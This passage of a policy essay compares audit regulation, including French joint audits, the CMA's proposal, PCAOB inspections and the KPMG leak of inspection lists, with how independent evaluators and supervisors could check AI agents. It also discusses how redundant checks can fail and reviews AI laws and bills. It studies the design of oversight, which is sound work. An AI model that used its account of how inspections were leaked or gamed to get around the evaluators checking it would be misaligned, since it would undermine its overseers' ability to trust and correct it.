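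Later studies have not settled the question. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021) found similar accruals in France and other European countries, and some evidence that French companies were more likely to narrowly beat profit targets, which can be a sign of manipulation. Biswas and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results in *Mandated joint audits*. They found that higher audit fees in France were associated with lower audit risk, and their tests of how readily auditors warn that a company may not survive also pointed to better audits. The two studies measure different things, and both compare countries that differ in many other ways.

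H3C points out that no major French listed company has gone bankrupt because of fraud, and credits the presence of two auditors with exposing problems at the media group Vivendi Universal and the perfume chain Marionnaud. But H3C had an interest in defending the system it supervised, and such bankruptcies are rare enough that France may have been lucky. There is stronger evidence that joint audits preserve a choice of auditors than that they catch more errors.

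### Why Britain dropped the idea

The CMA wanted Britain to adopt joint audits mainly so that the market could survive the loss of a Big Four firm. Most FTSE 350 companies would have needed two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four, and each auditor would have received at least 30% of the fee. If a Big Four firm failed, the smaller firm already working on the audit would have been better placed to take over. The CMA expected the smaller firms to earn at least 10–12% of FTSE 350 audit fees after ten years.

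The CMA exempted the largest companies at first because the smaller firms weren't ready to audit them. The regulator could instead have sent another firm to review those audits while they were under way. The reviewer would have answered only to the regulator and would not have signed the accounts. This could work well for AI too, since a reviewer has no client to please and can stop a mistake before a deployment starts.

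The CMA rejected shared audits because the smaller firm would do narrow tasks and never learn to run a whole audit. Similarly, a small AI evaluator might spend years running another evaluator's biology tests and still be unable to replace that evaluator.

Critics said that two firms could miss errors that fell between their areas of work, and that managers might exploit disagreements between them. They also objected to the cost. The CMA cited academic estimates that fees would rise by 25–50%, while H3C gives 10–30%. Finance chiefs and audit committee chairs at large French companies told the CMA almost unanimously that the critics were wrong. They were used to the system, but their companies also paid for it, so their support is some evidence for it.

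Most respondents to a government consultation opposed the plan, according to BEIS's *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (2021), a summary by the business ministry. The government then preferred a form of shared audit, but Hinks's *Government reneges on audit reform* reports that this idea had faded from discussion long before ministers abandoned the wider reforms on 20 January 2026. Ministers said the changes would cost large companies too much, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). The operator can therefore learn little from the decision about whether joint audits work.

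### When people relax because someone else is checking

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which could apply to auditors.

- Extra parts can create new ways to fail. A new guard may turn out to be working for the attackers. If a second evaluator connects its monitoring software to the grid's control system, hackers gain another way in.
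- People may do less when they know that others share the job. An evaluator short of time may skip a tedious test because it assumes that the other evaluator will run it.
- People may take more risks when they feel better protected. A developer might cut its own testing because two outsiders will examine the agent anyway.

The last effect alone could cancel the benefit of a second auditor. Suppose one agent in ten is faulty and a single auditor misses 20% of faults. Then 2% of the agents it examines are faulty and get through. Adding a second auditor that has half its misses in common with the first cuts the miss rate to 11%. But if the developer tests less and twice as many agents are faulty, 0.2 × 0.11 = 2.2% of agents are faulty and get through.

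Auditors would have to become much less careful for that alone to cancel the benefit of adding a second one. If a lone auditor misses 20% of faults and errors are independent, two auditors do worse than one only if each misses more than about 45%, since 0.45² is about 0.2. If half of each auditor's misses are shared, the threshold is about 34%. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to watch how auditors behave when they work in pairs, but not to prefer one auditor in general.

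Other researchers have found overlapping checks that work. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described how crews on American aircraft carriers constantly watch each other's work during flight operations. These crews train together and see the results of a mistake immediately, whereas two AI evaluators in different cities may not learn for years that both skipped the same test.

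The law can discourage auditors from relying on each other. Under the CMA's plan, if one firm made a mistake that the other should have noticed, both would have been liable. H3C acknowledges that French inspectors still find shortcomings in how joint auditors review each other's work, so liability doesn't fully solve the problem. The operator could also require each evaluator to submit its findings before seeing the other's, and keep secret which tests a second team will repeat.

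### Secrets, scarce experts and conflicting verdicts

Each evaluator with deep access adds to the risk that a developer's secrets will leak, a risk that METR's security incidents showed. Dividing the work limits how many secrets each one holds. But joint auditors need to read each other's evidence, so a thorough review gives both many of the same secrets. They could do these reviews on a computer at the developer's offices, where neither can take copies away.

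Good evaluators are also scarce. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of 2.5 people working for eleven weeks. Doing one such assessment a year for each of the six companies in the White House accord would occupy fewer than four people, if each works 45 weeks a year. If two evaluators each assessed every company twice a year, the work would need about 15 people in total. These assessments would cover only how much AI speeds up research, and the other risks need different specialists.

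Splitting a good team to get a second opinion can therefore add coordination costs without catching more faults. If the full team would miss 20% of faults and each half would miss 45%, the two halves together would still miss about 20%, even if their errors were independent.

When evaluators disagree, the developer will prefer the favourable report, but the operator should not treat the objection as noise. Suppose one agent in ten is faulty, and each of two evaluators independently misses 20% of faulty agents and objects to 5% of safe ones. They would disagree about roughly 12% of agents, and about 27% of those would be faulty. Of the agents both approved, only about 0.5% would be faulty.

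When two evaluators disagree, it would be better to rerun the test behind the objection on a frozen copy of the agent, with both evaluators present, than to bring in a third to break the tie, because a majority vote can overrule a correct objection. The agent should stay off the grid until the developer has fixed the fault or the evaluators have established that the order was safe. The contract should say who pays for the delay, or the developer will press the evaluator that objected to back down.

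### How the PCAOB supervises auditors

Someone also has to check whether the auditors do good work. Before 2002 the big American accounting firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report around the time Enron collapsed. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Auditors of companies listed in the United States must register with it.

Every year, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) visit audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients. They visit other firms at least every three years. They choose which audits to examine, read the files and question the staff. The PCAOB publishes the serious faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration.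 The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board members, approves its budget and standards, and can overturn its penalties.

A supervisor can become a single point of failure. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine, with help from former and current PCAOB employees. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the audit files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on staff exams. The leak undermined the inspections for every investor who relied on them, even if KPMG's clients had done nothing wrong.

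The PCAOB also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC, and the plan failed only because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, down from about $400 million for 2025, which the SEC must still approve. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board will overhaul its inspections to find faults more quickly and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes financial harm.

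Some other changes in 2026 would reduce outside scrutiny. In June, the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms must have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it has also strengthened enforcement by creating five specialist units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It is too early to tell whether these changes will make audits better or worse.

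### A supervisor for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the PCAOB, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also propose a separate accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so that an evaluator could be endorsed for cyber tests without claiming expertise in biology. They want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published reviews of auditors' work, and these reviews could start without a new law.

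Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body, which could draw on the developers' expertise and might change its rules faster than a government can. But if the developers controlled it, they could write standards they already meet. It could also have the same weakness as accounting firms' reviews of each other, in which a reviewer that expects to be reviewed in turn has a reason to be lenient. The body would be more useful for agreeing on technical formats, such as how to record a test so that someone else can repeat it, than for disciplining evaluators.

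Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, argues for accreditation because, without shared standards, two developers could both keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She also points out that people who understand models and people who can examine a company's controls have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start and to submit to independent quality reviews.

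Her commercial interest doesn't make this wrong. Accreditation is most useful when developers choose their own evaluators, because it keeps out the worst ones. But rules that suit a large assurance firm, such as requiring years of documented procedures, could exclude a small research group that is better at finding dangerous behaviour. Accreditation should therefore test whether evaluators can find planted faults as well as whether they keep good records.

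A supervisor could also make evaluators too similar by requiring them all to use one list of tests. It should instead specify what evaluators must be able to find and let them choose different methods.

If the supervisor closes or loses the public's trust, existing accreditations could stay valid for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while another body takes over. A permanent second supervisor would be a more doubtful remedy, since evaluators could choose the more lenient one unless they needed approval from both.

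### Tests that governments should do themselves

Some tests require knowledge that governments keep secret. An evaluator may need to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for this risk. A private evaluator without classified information might miss a dangerous answer, and giving that information to several evaluators would create new risks.

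Public bodies also don't need developers as paying clients, and a law could give them a right of access that no developer could withdraw. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

But a government may want to use the model it is testing, or may want its own country's companies to beat foreign competitors. Outsiders also can't check a classified result. A second government could provide some protection, as when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 before their release. Close allies often share intelligence and methods, though, so they may share mistakes too. For the switching agent, power engineers have most of the necessary knowledge, and the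 operator has little reason to keep the tests inside a government agency.

### What the laws and bills require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would probably treat the switching agent as high-risk, because its failure could endanger people who depend on the electricity supply. Yet the Act lets the developer of such a system check its own compliance. It requires an outside certifier only for some other products, including certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. National authorities must approve these certifiers, but the developer usually chooses among them and needs only one.

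The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. A company that can't find an evaluator may go ahead without one if it searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and takes the extra uncertainty into account. The code uses the plural "evaluators" but sets no minimum number.

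California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers and set duties by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a later revision by Representative Lori Trahan with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

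| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | The developer may check most systems itself, and the others need one approved certifier |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary | Independent evaluators whom the developer appoints, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer must disclose its use of third parties |
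| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Independent audits in the July version, and a federal regulator that could block dangerous models in the revised one |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, under revision | Evaluators would not need a licence |

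The proposals differ most on who does the checking. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would not depend on developers for income, but they would all answer to one government. Anthropic's draft would let new evaluators start work quickly without a licence, but the government would then have no licence to revoke if one did poor work.

None of the European and Californian rules requires a developer to have more than one outside evaluator. Congress could set a higher minimum in the federal bills. Until a legislature does so, an operator that wants a second evaluator has to get the developer to agree to one by contract.
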